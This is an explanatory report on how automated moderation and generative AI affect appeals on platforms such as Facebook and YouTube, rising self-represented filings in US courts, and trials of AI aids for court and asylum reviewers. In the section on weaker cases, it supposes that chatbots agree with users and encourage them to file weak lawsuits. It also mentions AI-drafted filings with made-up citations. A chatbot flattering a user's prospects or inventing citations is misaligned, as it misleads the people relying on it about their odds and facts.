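Meta uses three main kinds of software to find violations on Facebook, according to an EU transparency report (Meta, 2024). Rate limits stop accounts that act so fast they are probably bots. Matching software finds copies of posts that Meta has already judged. AI models estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule, then remove it, show it to fewer people or pass it to a human reviewer.

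Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must explain moderation decisions to the affected users and review those decisions on request. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, usually for free because the platform pays. The platform must engage with the body's rulings in good faith but does not have to follow them. People who report a post can appeal too if the platform leaves it up, so a report can lead to an appeal whether the platform removes the post or keeps it.

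A court gets more cases when more people choose to sue. A platform that removes more posts gives more people something to appeal, and nobody has to notice a shorter wait first. The number of appeals follows from simple arithmetic:

appeals = decisions × appeal rate

The appeal rate, the share of decisions that people appeal, depends partly on how often the platform is wrong, since people are more likely to appeal a mistake. Suppose a platform removes a million posts a quarter and gets 5 percent of them wrong. If people appeal 20 percent of the wrong removals and 2 percent of the correct ones, they file 10,000 plus 19,000, or 29,000 appeals. Then the platform automates, removes two million posts a quarter and gets 10 percent wrong. If people appeal at the same rates for wrong and correct removals, they now file 40,000 plus 36,000, or 76,000 appeals. Staff who can handle 40,000 appeals a quarter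 had spare capacity before the change but now fall behind by 36,000 each quarter.

The appeal rate also depends on what people stand to lose. In mid-2024, advertisers and sellers appealed a quarter of the removals of their business content on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, while users appealed 7 percent of the removals of ordinary Facebook posts.

### YouTube in spring 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home, YouTube chose to let software remove more videos without a human check rather than remove fewer. It accepted lower accuracy as a result, particularly for violent extremism and child safety. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020. That was more than double the first-quarter total, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement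 during Covid-19* (2020).

Appeals against YouTube's video removals rose from 166,000 in the first quarter to 325,000 in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos in the second quarter, granting 50 percent of appeals, up from 25 percent in the first.

People appealed about 3 percent of removals in both quarters, so the growth in appeals came almost entirely from the larger number of removals. The steady appeal rate is a little surprising, because a higher error rate should have raised it. One reason may be that YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties it records against an account, for videos that no human had reviewed. Losing a video without a strike does the uploader less harm, so fewer people would bother to appeal.

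YouTube had expected more appeals and devoted extra resources to reviewing them quickly. The lockdowns may also have changed what people uploaded and how much time they had to complain, so software was not the only difference between the two quarters.

### Facebook after January 2025

In January 2025, Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence level others needed before removing a post, and relied more on user reports for less serious violations. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes in the United States fell by half, and that appeals and restored posts also fell. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations.

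The table compares Facebook in the EU before and after the change, using the 2024 report and Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Each period is six months long.

| | Decisions | Appeals | Appeal rate | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed, April–September 2024 | 49.4 million | 3.51 million | 7.1 percent | 25 percent |
| Posts removed, January–June 2025 | 23.8 million | 2.25 million | 9.5 percent | 35 percent |
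| Accounts closed, April–September 2024 | 87.8 million | 5.13 million | 5.8 percent | 29 percent |
| Accounts closed, January–June 2025 | 108.7 million | 3.80 million | 3.5 percent | 23 percent |
| Marketplace listings removed, April–September 2024 | 9.0 million | 1.13 million | 12.6 percent | 33 percent |
| Marketplace listings removed, January–June 2025 | 10.1 million | 0.14 million | 1.4 percent | 8 percent |

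Removals of posts fell by 52 percent and appeals by 36 percent, apparently the reverse of the YouTube episode, though the January change may not be the main cause. About 36 million of the 49 million removals in 2024 were for violations that Meta did not itemize, and people appealed only about 6 percent of them. Such removals almost disappeared from the 2025 figures, while removals in the itemized categories rose, with spam removals up by almost half.

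Hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence are a better test because Meta cut automation heavily there. Automated removals in these three categories fell by 61 percent, from 1.88 million to 0.73 million. Other removals tripled, so total removals rose by 13 percent, and appeals fell by only 8 percent. User reports and human reviewers seem to have replaced much of the software's work, so the appeals staff got little relief. The comparison is approximate because Meta also rewrote some of its rules and renamed categories.

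Removing fewer posts can also bring complaints from people who wanted posts taken down. Appeals by people who had reported a post that Meta left up rose by 14 percent, to 1.94 million.

Appeal rates can change sharply, as the other rows of the table show. Meta closed 24 percent more accounts but received 26 percent fewer appeals. One possible reason is that more of those accounts were fake, so fewer owners had reason to appeal. On Marketplace, where people sell things to each other, removals rose by 13 percent while appeals fell by 87 percent. Sellers are unlikely to have lost interest in appealing that quickly, so Meta probably changed how it counted or offered appeals.

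Software faults can also cause many mistakes at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. A single error in a court's software would rarely give so many people a grievance on the same day.

### Appeals that leave the platform

Since the Digital Services Act took effect, users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which have reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Facebook and Instagram decided half of the appeals from account holders within 0.9 hours in the first half of 2025, up from 0.6 hours in mid-2024. At that speed and volume, software probably settles many of the appeals.

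Outside bodies handle far fewer disputes than platforms do and take much longer. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes about platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and it had decided roughly 10,300 of those by the end of March, taking an average of 65 days. The law allows 90 days in normal cases.

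Eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe rose from 177 in April 2025 to 1,595 in March 2026. Faster decisions can't explain this, because the wait grew from the average of "a few weeks" given in the centre's first report, *Transparency Report* (2025). The centre had begun to accept disputes about Instagram, suspended accounts and scams, and campaign groups had started to send cases in bulk. One non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts after a single football match.

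In 72 percent of its decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform did not provide the disputed content. It overturned the platform in 59 percent of the about 2,900 cases it could review. The rate was 52 percent for removed content, 63 percent for content the platform had left up, and 35 percent for suspended accounts, the last based on fewer than 150 cases.

Default rulings also inflate the results of User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. It found against the platform in 84.4 percent of concluded cases, but in 72.1 percent of those where it carried out a full legal review, Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that it is useful. Neither rate measures how often platforms are wrong, because people who take a dispute this far tend to have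 stronger cases than those who give up.

Winning a dispute often changes little for the user. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13 percent. Users who knew this would have less reason to dispute Meta's decisions, yet more than 80 percent of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe concern Facebook or Instagram. Filing is free, and few users are likely to know how rarely Meta follows the recommendations.

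### Problems with the counts

Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' own reports with the public database where platforms must record each decision. In principle, the two should match. YouTube reported 30 million removals and other restrictions made on its own initiative under its content rules, but the database held 170,000. For the same number of appeals, the appeal rate would be about 175 times as high if calculated from the database instead of the report. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labeled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated, so researchers can't use the database to compare appeals of those platforms' automated and human decisions.

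Definitions of an appeal also change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company stopped counting complaints about age restrictions and similar measures in YouTube's appeals total, so a comparison with earlier years would show a false drop. Automattic's *Report Appeals* page shows that the company, which owns Tumblr, classed 159 of 161 appeals as invalid. That figure reflects what Automattic accepts as an appeal more than the accuracy of its moderation.

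Platforms also influence how many people appeal. Users can't appeal a removal they never hear about, and Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* reports that the rate at which Meta notified users rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram between 2024 and 2025. That increase alone could have raised the appeal rate, even if moderation was no more or less accurate. A platform can also reduce appeals by hiding the appeal button. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do too little to tell users about outside appeal bodies. It received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months.

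A count of successful appeals also misses some mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that outside rulings reveal errors the platform had upheld, which are missing from its own count of reversals. Mistakes that nobody appeals are missing from both the rulings and the count.

### Are people using AI to appeal?

Platforms and dispute bodies do not publish counts of AI-written appeals, so nobody can say how common they are. AI is easier to find in the disputed content. In one case at Appeals Centre Europe, someone had used AI to put a false voiceover on a newsreader's report about the war in Ukraine. The organization that submitted the dispute had noticed many similar videos.

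AI saves little effort on an appeal that takes a few clicks. It could help more with finding the rule that a platform misapplied and with taking disputes to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which accepts forms in only seven languages. Programs that file appeals automatically would matter most, because people appeal so few removals. In early 2025, about 21.5 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU went unappealed. Most removals were probably correct, since Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91 percent of Facebook removals worldwide are correct. At that rate, about 2.1 million of the EU removals were mistakes, but appeals led Meta to restore fewer than 0.8 million posts. If software appealed just one in ten of the unappealed removals, the number of appeals would almost double.

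## Rising filings since generative AI, and how far AI explains them

AI use is easier to trace in courts than on social media platforms. In the United States, the complaint that starts a lawsuit is usually a public document, and clerks record whether each side has a lawyer. Researchers can therefore count the people who sue without a lawyer and look for signs of AI in their complaints.

### Suing without a lawyer

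A self-represented litigant ("pro se" in American usage) is a party in court without a lawyer. Federal court is hard for these litigants because the filing fee is $405, about double the median in state courts, and a complaint must set out facts that make the claim plausible. For two decades, the share of federal civil cases involving a self-represented litigant stayed at about 11 percent.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass lawsuits. The table uses their figures, which come from two official databases that count cases differently.

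| Fiscal year | Self-represented filings | Share, courts' administrative office | Share, Federal Judicial Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before AI | 23,210 | about 11 percent | about 14 percent |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4 percent | 14.9 percent |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5 percent | 17.1 percent |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8 percent | 19.9 percent |

The levels in the two databases differ by about three points, but both show a rise of about six. In 2025, federal courts received 31,170 more civil cases than in an average year before generative AI, an increase of 14 percent. Self-represented litigants accounted for 59 percent of the extra cases.

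Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only self-represented plaintiffs and found a similar rise, from 11.3 percent of filings before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9 percent afterwards. The share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. It did not clearly jump at the release, but it then grew by 3 points a year, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. A gradual climb would fit people slowly discovering what a chatbot can do, but it would also fit any other cause that built up after 2022.

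AI probably explains little of the increase in 2023. Self-represented filings were already 4,000 above their long-run average that year, but Shah and Levy found AI-generated text in only 1 percent of the complaints they sampled from 2023.

### New plaintiffs or former clients?

Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

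Some of these plaintiffs might have hired a lawyer before. Shah and Levy adapt a model by the economist Gary Becker, in which people compare the price of a service with the value of not having to do the work themselves. If a lawyer costs $5,000, a plaintiff hires one when the better odds and saved effort are worth more than that. If a chatbot makes the lawyer's help worth $1,000 less, everyone who valued it at between $5,000 and $6,000 will go without. They would have sued anyway, so they raise the self-represented share without adding filings. Only people who would otherwise have stayed out of court add to the total.

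In Cohen-Sasson's counts, self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, and lawyers filed 1,017 fewer. Even if every case that lawyers no longer filed had become a self-represented one, that would explain less than half of the increase in self-represented filings. This assumes that lawyers would otherwise have filed as many cases as before. Shah and Levy's broader count shows lawyers filing somewhat more than their long-run average, which allows for less switching to self-representation.

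The growth is also concentrated in particular kinds of case. Shah and Levy ranked 86 case types by how often people represented themselves before AI, then split them into a "simple" and a "complex" group. The simple group includes foreclosure, job discrimination and civil rights (about half of civil rights cases involved a self-represented litigant). The complex group includes patents, insurance and product liability, where fewer than one case in 20 did. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. Cohen-Sasson likewise found large increases in civil rights cases (from 28 to 36 percent) and almost none in intellectual property.

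This is the pattern one would expect if AI had made drafting easier. About 63 percent of the simple cases are of types for which the federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms, so much of the work is telling a story in the right format. A patent suit needs expert witnesses and months of exchanging evidence, so drafting a good complaint is only a small part of the work. The evidence would be stronger if Shah and Levy had sorted the cases by something other than past self-representation, because anything that leads more people to sue alone, including a lack of money, is likely to show up most where people were already doing it.

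### Debt, enforcement and immigration

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked economic causes of rising filings. Household debt has reached $18.8 trillion, and more low-income borrowers are falling behind on payments. People who cannot pay a credit card bill get sued and cannot afford a lawyer either. Self-represented filings rose by 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis.

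Debt can't explain much of the recent rise in the way the essay describes, because people sued over unpaid bills are defendants, and there are fewer self-represented defendants than before. Hardship could still lead people to sue, for example when a lender is foreclosing on their home. But self-represented filings in 2025 were 79 percent above their long-run average, a much larger rise than the one after 2008, even though there was no comparable recession.

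The essay also notes that the upward trend began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In the Federal Judicial Center's figures, the share rose from 12.5 percent in 2021 to 14.1 percent in 2022, but it had also been 14.1 percent in 2019, so the early part of the trend looks like a recovery from the pandemic. Cohen-Sasson's estimates barely changed when he allowed for the pandemic.

Its best argument may be that federal agencies have cut back enforcement, and some people whose complaints they would once have pursued may have gone to court themselves. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had lost 70 percent of its attorneys. This explanation fits the prominence of civil rights cases and the timing of the largest increase, in fiscal 2025, but not the increase in fiscal 2024,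 which ended before the administration changed.

Immigration is another cause, separate from AI. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that the state's chief federal magistrate judge expects civil filings to double in 2026, which he attributes to both petitions from immigration detainees and AI-assisted lawsuits. Shah and Levy's simple group includes these petitions, more than half of which involved self-represented litigants even before generative AI, so a wave of detentions could raise the national count.

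A purely local cause is easier to rule out, because in all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded those of the state's busiest year before generative AI.

Easier drafting explains the whole pattern better than any rival cause. It would raise the number of plaintiffs but not defendants, matter most in cases that depend on a written story, and start to matter in 2024. But the largest jump came in a year when enforcement collapsed and chatbots improved, and filing counts alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

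### Signs of AI in the complaints

Shah and Levy drew 200 federal complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged 1 of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the early 2026 figure could plausibly be from 13 to 24 percent.

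The Georgetown essay objects that the main accuracy test of Pangram did not include legal text, and that detectors tend to wrongly flag writing by people whose first language isn't English. The complaints from before ChatGPT partly answer these objections, because they are the same kind of document and the detector wrongly flagged only one in 800. They can't show how many AI-written complaints it missed.

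The essay also describes its sample as self-represented filings, but the sample includes complaints by lawyers. These are probably overrepresented, because the documents come from a public archive that depends on uploads, mostly by attorneys, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share for self-represented filings is higher than 18 percent.

Cohen-Sasson studied only complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, 12,842 of them, about civil rights and a mixed category of other federal statutes. He scored each complaint on three features common in AI-generated prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the share of earlier complaints that scored just as high. That left 13.9 percent of freely written complaints and 4.3 percent of those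 on court forms, or 9.8 percent overall.

Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 6,420 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release. That was 2,270 more than the earlier average, and the additional cases made up 35 percent of the new total. If 10 percent of all their complaints were visibly AI-drafted, and nobody would have filed those without AI, they would account for a little over a quarter of the increase. The two categories he sampled had unusually large increases, so the true fraction might be lower. But his method misses people who used a chatbot to find the right statute or check a draft and then wrote the complaint themselves.

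#### From 10 to 98 percent

State courts handle nearly all American cases, and Stanford University researchers have tried to measure AI use in four such courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary by the researchers, reports that signs of AI drafting were nearly absent in 2022 but appeared in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), the share in San Francisco was also above a third, and both figures exclude debt collection cases.

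The same researchers found that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing is hard for detectors to classify because it is repetitive and uses a narrow vocabulary. To identify signs of AI use in legal documents, the researchers compared filings from before ChatGPT with nearly 1,000 that they knew AI had helped to write, because judges had found made-up citations in them, a notorious chatbot error.

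Suppose a detector gives a high score to 60 percent of the filings with made-up citations and to 5 percent of the old filings. If 25 percent of this year's complaints score high, about 36 percent of them must be AI-assisted, because 60 percent of 36 plus 5 percent of the remaining 64 is about 25. With a stricter setting, fewer filings in all three groups would score high, but the estimate would stay about the same. The method's weakness is that its known AI filings come from people careless enough to leave in fake cases. A careful user's text may look more like an ordinary lawyer's, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

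People without lawyers used AI the most. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that 72 percent of their complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI in 2026, up from 19 percent in 2024. About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI.

Counting AI-written complaints does not show how many complaints AI caused. Dan Ho, a law professor who worked on the study, notes that many people now use a chatbot where they used to search the internet or visit a library, and some of them would have sued either way. If AI only changed how people wrote complaints, the 72 percent could be accurate even though the court received no extra cases. To show that AI raised filings, a study would have to compare places or groups with different access to it. That is difficult because everyone in the country got ChatGPT on the same day, and Shah and Levy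 call their own paper descriptive for this reason.

### Are the new cases weaker?

When filing gets cheaper, claims with a lower chance of winning become worth pursuing, so the extra cases should be weaker on average than the old ones.

This is hard to check because many recent cases are still open. Suppose half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18. Among cases filed a year ago, only the quick ones have closed, so the court appears to have become faster, and the only known outcomes are those of the quick cases. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by comparing only cases filed at least 180 days earlier and counting only closures within the first 180 days.

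Outcomes changed little among self-represented cases that closed within 180 days. Judges dismissed 60 percent of them before generative AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent, and the litigants' defeats fell from 19 to 13 percent. Their clear wins stayed below 1 percent in both periods.

Among freely written complaints, Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1 percent of those his method flagged and 53.6 percent of the rest. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (48 percent against 39). Plaintiffs in flagged cases won about as rarely as the others (3 of 47 judgments against 28 of 333), but there were too few judgments for this comparison to mean much.

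The results are compatible. If about 14 percent of complaints are AI-drafted and courts dismiss those 7.5 points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

Part of Cohen-Sasson's gap may also come from the open-case problem. He looked at cases that had closed by the end of his data, and older cases had more time to close. AI drafting became more common every year, so the flagged cases are newer on average, and a larger share of the closed ones will have closed quickly. Dismissal before the defendant answers is one of the quickest ways for a case to end.

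If AI-drafted complaints really do fare worse, one possible reason is that they lack specific facts. They contain more legal citations (about 6 per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in unflagged complaints), but federal judges mostly want facts, which only the plaintiff can supply. Another possible reason is that chatbots tend to agree with their users. A plaintiff with an 8 percent chance of winning $10,000 should not spend $1,000 on a lawsuit, but will if a chatbot's encouragement makes the chance look like 25 percent. In that case AI raises the payoff the plaintiff expects as well as lowering the cost.

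The effort of drafting may also never have been good at keeping out weak cases. When Social Security offices closed, people with valid claims gave up at least as readily as people without them. If the difficulty of writing a complaint deterred people mainly because they had less schooling, the plaintiffs who now file with a chatbot's help may have claims about as good as everyone else's.

### Surges outside the federal courts

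The widest survey of rising demand is the collection of 84 cases by Schmitz and colleagues. They used a language model to search 13 areas of government in 12 countries, which turned up 2,288 services. A service counted as a case if AI could plausibly make filing easier, there was evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change. Fewer than one service in 20 met all three conditions, and most failed on the last. People checked every case the model proposed.

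Cases turned up in 11 of the countries. Nineteen concern courts and other legal services, ten concern complaints to regulators and nine concern benefits. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

Schmitz and colleagues say that their method can't establish whether AI caused any of these surges or how common such surges are. Many things affect demand, and at some of the services they charted, yearly volumes began growing before ChatGPT. They do argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. But officials could share a mistake because they read the same news about AI, and an office with a growing backlog may prefer a cause outside its control. Their selection of cases also misses surges that nobody linked to AI.

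The German social courts are among the clearest cases. Some of them reported 55 percent more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims, according to a report by the legal news site LTO that Schmitz and colleagues cite. Benefit claimants pay no court fees there, so the main deterrent was the effort of writing a lawsuit. They now challenge refusals more often when a lot of money is at stake, though there is no evidence that they win more often. But the figure covers only some courts, and caseloads also depend on the benefit rules and on how many claims the agencies refuse. Refusal figures for the same year would help to separate these effects from that of AI.

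The link to AI is less clear in Australia. The Federal Court assigned 861 proceedings involving self-represented litigants to judges in fiscal 2025–26, up from 477 a year earlier. However, its figures do not link the increase to AI, as EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) points out.

American state courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* raises the possibility that generative AI was responsible, since contract disputes drove the increase and nothing in the economy seemed to explain it. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators don't know for certain. AI is an unlikely cause that early, because few federal complaints showed any sign of AI use in 2023. Contract cases also include debt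 collection suits, which companies file in bulk through lawyers, and the Georgetown essay describes growth in household debt, which is an economic reason for more of these suits.

Researchers disagree about how AI will affect filings in state courts. Shah and Levy think the effect is probably larger there than in federal courts, because if AI can get people through demanding federal procedure, it should also get them through simpler state procedure. Schmitz and colleagues argue that services that take more effort to use are more exposed to rising demand, because the effort has been deterring more people. On that view, a small claims court with a one-page form would attract fewer new filers. The Stanford figures show that people in state courts use AI a great deal, but not whether more people are suing.

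### Cheaper filing, not faster courts

If faster decisions had attracted these cases, the wait would have fallen before filings rose, but in the federal courts it did not. The share of self-represented cases that closed within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range, and cases with lawyers also took about as long as before.

The courts had not automated their decisions either. Interim guidance from 2024 bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, according to Shah and Levy. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that more than 60 percent of federal judges have used AI at least once. But that figure includes judges who tried it only once, and cases would have closed sooner if judges' use of AI had made much difference. Some offices in Schmitz and colleagues' collection responded to a surge with their own AI tools, but they did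 so after demand had risen.

To the extent that AI caused these surges, it was therefore mostly filer-side AI, and the new cases are latent demand released by easier filing, not induced demand. The surges resemble the jump in debt filings when Chile's courts went online more than anything that followed the addition of judges in Italy or Bulgaria. They are therefore weak evidence about the effects of office-side AI. If a court automated its decisions, filings might rise further or hardly at all.

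Vermont is a partial exception. Self-represented litigants filed about 45 cases a year in its federal court before 2022 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new cases asked the court to order US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that handles green cards and naturalization, to decide an application. Some applicants had been waiting two years or more. Online groups shared instructions for suing without a lawyer, and one guide on Reddit described getting a first draft from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and paying a lawyer $150 to check it.

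The applicants picked Vermont because it has a small court with a fast docket, and the rules let them sue there. The court's speed mainly affected where they sued, while the wait at the immigration agency was what drove them to sue, so the agency's backlog produced filings in court. If the agency's staff can decide only so many applications, each one that a judge moves forward makes other applicants wait a little longer, which gives them a reason to sue as well. Vermont is too small to change the national figures much. Without it, the self-represented share in 2024 would have been half a percentage point lower.

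In the simple queue model, a surge in demand with no extra capacity lengthens the wait. The federal courts have avoided this so far by closing more cases. The number of self-represented cases closed within 180 days rose from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000 by mid-2025. Judges in Bulgaria also decided more cases when more came in. Most of these federal cases ended in dismissal or settlement, which takes a judge far less time than a trial, and self-represented cases are still only about a sixth of all civil filings. The slower cases from 2025 had not had time to finish when Shah and Levy collected their data, so those cases could still show a longer wait.

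### Access and overload

One argument for welcoming the surge is that more self-represented litigants now settle. About 390 of their cases a quarter settled within 180 days before AI, and more than 900 did by mid-2025. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, so each additional settlement came with about two and a half additional dismissals, compared with about three dismissals per settlement before. The data do not include settlement amounts, which may be very small. But several hundred more people a quarter reached some kind of agreement, and few of them could have gone to court with a lawyer's help.

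Many of the new plaintiffs also seem to be new to the courts. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79 percent of the people who filed flagged complaints had not appeared before, compared with 70 percent of those who filed the others. He matched people by name within two categories of case, so some may have sued before in other kinds of case. Still, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mostly helps habitual litigants file more. He adds that being heard is valuable in itself, even for someone who loses.

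The poorest litigants have gained less. AI can write a complaint, but plaintiffs must still pay the $405 filing fee or ask the court to waive it. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked for a waiver fell from 42 to 36 percent. Because their total number grew so much, this still implies about 30 percent more people asking for waivers, but about 70 percent more who paid.

The argument for overload depends on what happens after a case is filed. A docket entry records each step in a case, such as a motion, a reply, an order or a hearing date. Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries to cases and found that, by the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. There were about 87 percent more such cases per court, and each produced on average 38 percent more entries (23.3 instead of 16.9). Nearly all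 the increase per case came from the simple group. The rise in entries averaged 64 percent over the whole period since late 2022, so most of it is recent.

Docket entries are an imperfect measure of work, since a one-line scheduling order counts as much as a motion that takes a judge a day. But self-represented cases already took a lot of work for their size. Judges have to read these complaints charitably, look past technical mistakes and often explain the procedure, as a lawyer otherwise would. A court can dismiss a weak complaint before the defendant answers, but only after someone has read it.

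Cases with lawyers on both sides also produced more docket entries, 22.5 per case instead of 18.2. These cases are four to five times as numerous as self-represented ones, so by a rough calculation their four extra entries per case add at least as much to a court's docket as the entire increase from self-represented cases. If the cause is lawyers drafting faster with AI, the extra paperwork comes as much from lawyers as from self-represented litigants. The Georgetown essay is right that describing people without lawyers as the burden leaves out much of the problem.

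Shah and Levy worry that the two sides will provoke each other into filing more, so that each dispute takes up more of a judge's time without coming any closer to being resolved. They also expect trouble for federal agencies, which are often the defendants in civil rights and immigration cases. A plaintiff can now produce a complaint in an evening, while a government lawyer still needs as long as before to write the agency's reply. Only Congress can create federal judgeships, and it last added a large number in 1990.

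## Trials of AI help for human reviewers

A court that can't get more judges can try to spend less time on each case. Several groups of researchers have tested whether AI helps with this by comparing reviewers who were given an AI tool with reviewers who weren't.

### Debts that nobody disputes

When a defendant ignores a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6 percent of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who check whether the plaintiff has documented the debt. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report that the staff review up to 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages 55 pages and must meet more than a dozen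 requirements.

Law students working with the researchers re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, to see what a four-minute review can miss. About 4 percent had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a debt past the four-year time limit. In 10 percent the court should have awarded less, and 32 percent contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

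The researchers then built a tool called the Default Assistant. It converts the file into text, finds the pages relevant to a requirement and copies out the relevant passages. A language model (GPT-4.1, now well behind the best models) uses those passages to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied" to the reviewer, who makes the decision. Each recommendation comes with a short reason and links to the highlighted originals.

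The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the tool. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. At that rate, 66 students would produce 792 reviews, but the analysis compares 204 reviews with the tool and 204 without it. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Students with the tool judged about 94 percent of requirements correctly, compared with about 88 percent for the others, a gain of 5.3 percentage points (6.0 percent in relative terms). They made roughly half as many mistakes and were 25.9 percent faster.

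"Faster" here means that students spent 25.9 percent less time per case, not that they reviewed 25.9 percent more cases per hour. With the tool, they took an average of about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49, so a case with seven requirements took about 4.3 minutes instead of 5.8. At that rate, a student could review 14 cases an hour instead of 10.4, or 35 percent more.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Without the tool, students reported minor errors in 31 percent of the cases that had none, and with it they did so in 18 percent. The tool had less effect on the number of real defects they found.

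| Defect | Cases with the defect | Found without the tool | Found with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Plaintiff asked for too much money | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Plaintiff should have corrected the filing | 44 | 38 | 39 |

In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Reducing false alarms, which were the students' problem, would therefore help the court little, but catching excessive demands would help debtors, if the result holds up in a larger sample.

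It is also unclear whether the court would save any time. Students with the tool took about as long per case as the staff already take without it, and Worledge and colleagues note that the saving would shrink if everyone worked under a tight time limit. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests a year take 2,000 hours, about one full-time attorney's work, so a 25.9 percent saving would free about a quarter of one person's time. The court may gain more from better decisions than from saved time.

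### Finding an answer and checking one

The tool saved the most time (34 percent) on the date of the last payment, which reviewers otherwise have to look for in several pages of records. It saved only 7 percent on the debtor's agreement, which is easy to find. AI seems to save reviewers time when checking an answer is quicker than finding it. Worledge and colleagues cite a similar result from Nielsen and colleagues, who tested 206 law students. AI that highlighted passages in legal complaints cut their time by 30 percent, but AI summaries alone saved no time.

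AI summaries seemed to save time in the British asylum system. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that staff with AI summaries reviewed interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, 23 minutes (32 percent) faster than staff without them. A search assistant for policy on applicants' home countries saved 37 minutes per case. In a sample of decisions, quality was about the same with and without each tool.

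These pilots are weaker evidence than the Los Angeles trial because the staff logged their own times and the Home Office chose offices that were available. Specialists also checked every summary beforehand and withdrew 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. If everyday use required the same check, checking would use up some of the 23 minutes saved. Some staff said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from.

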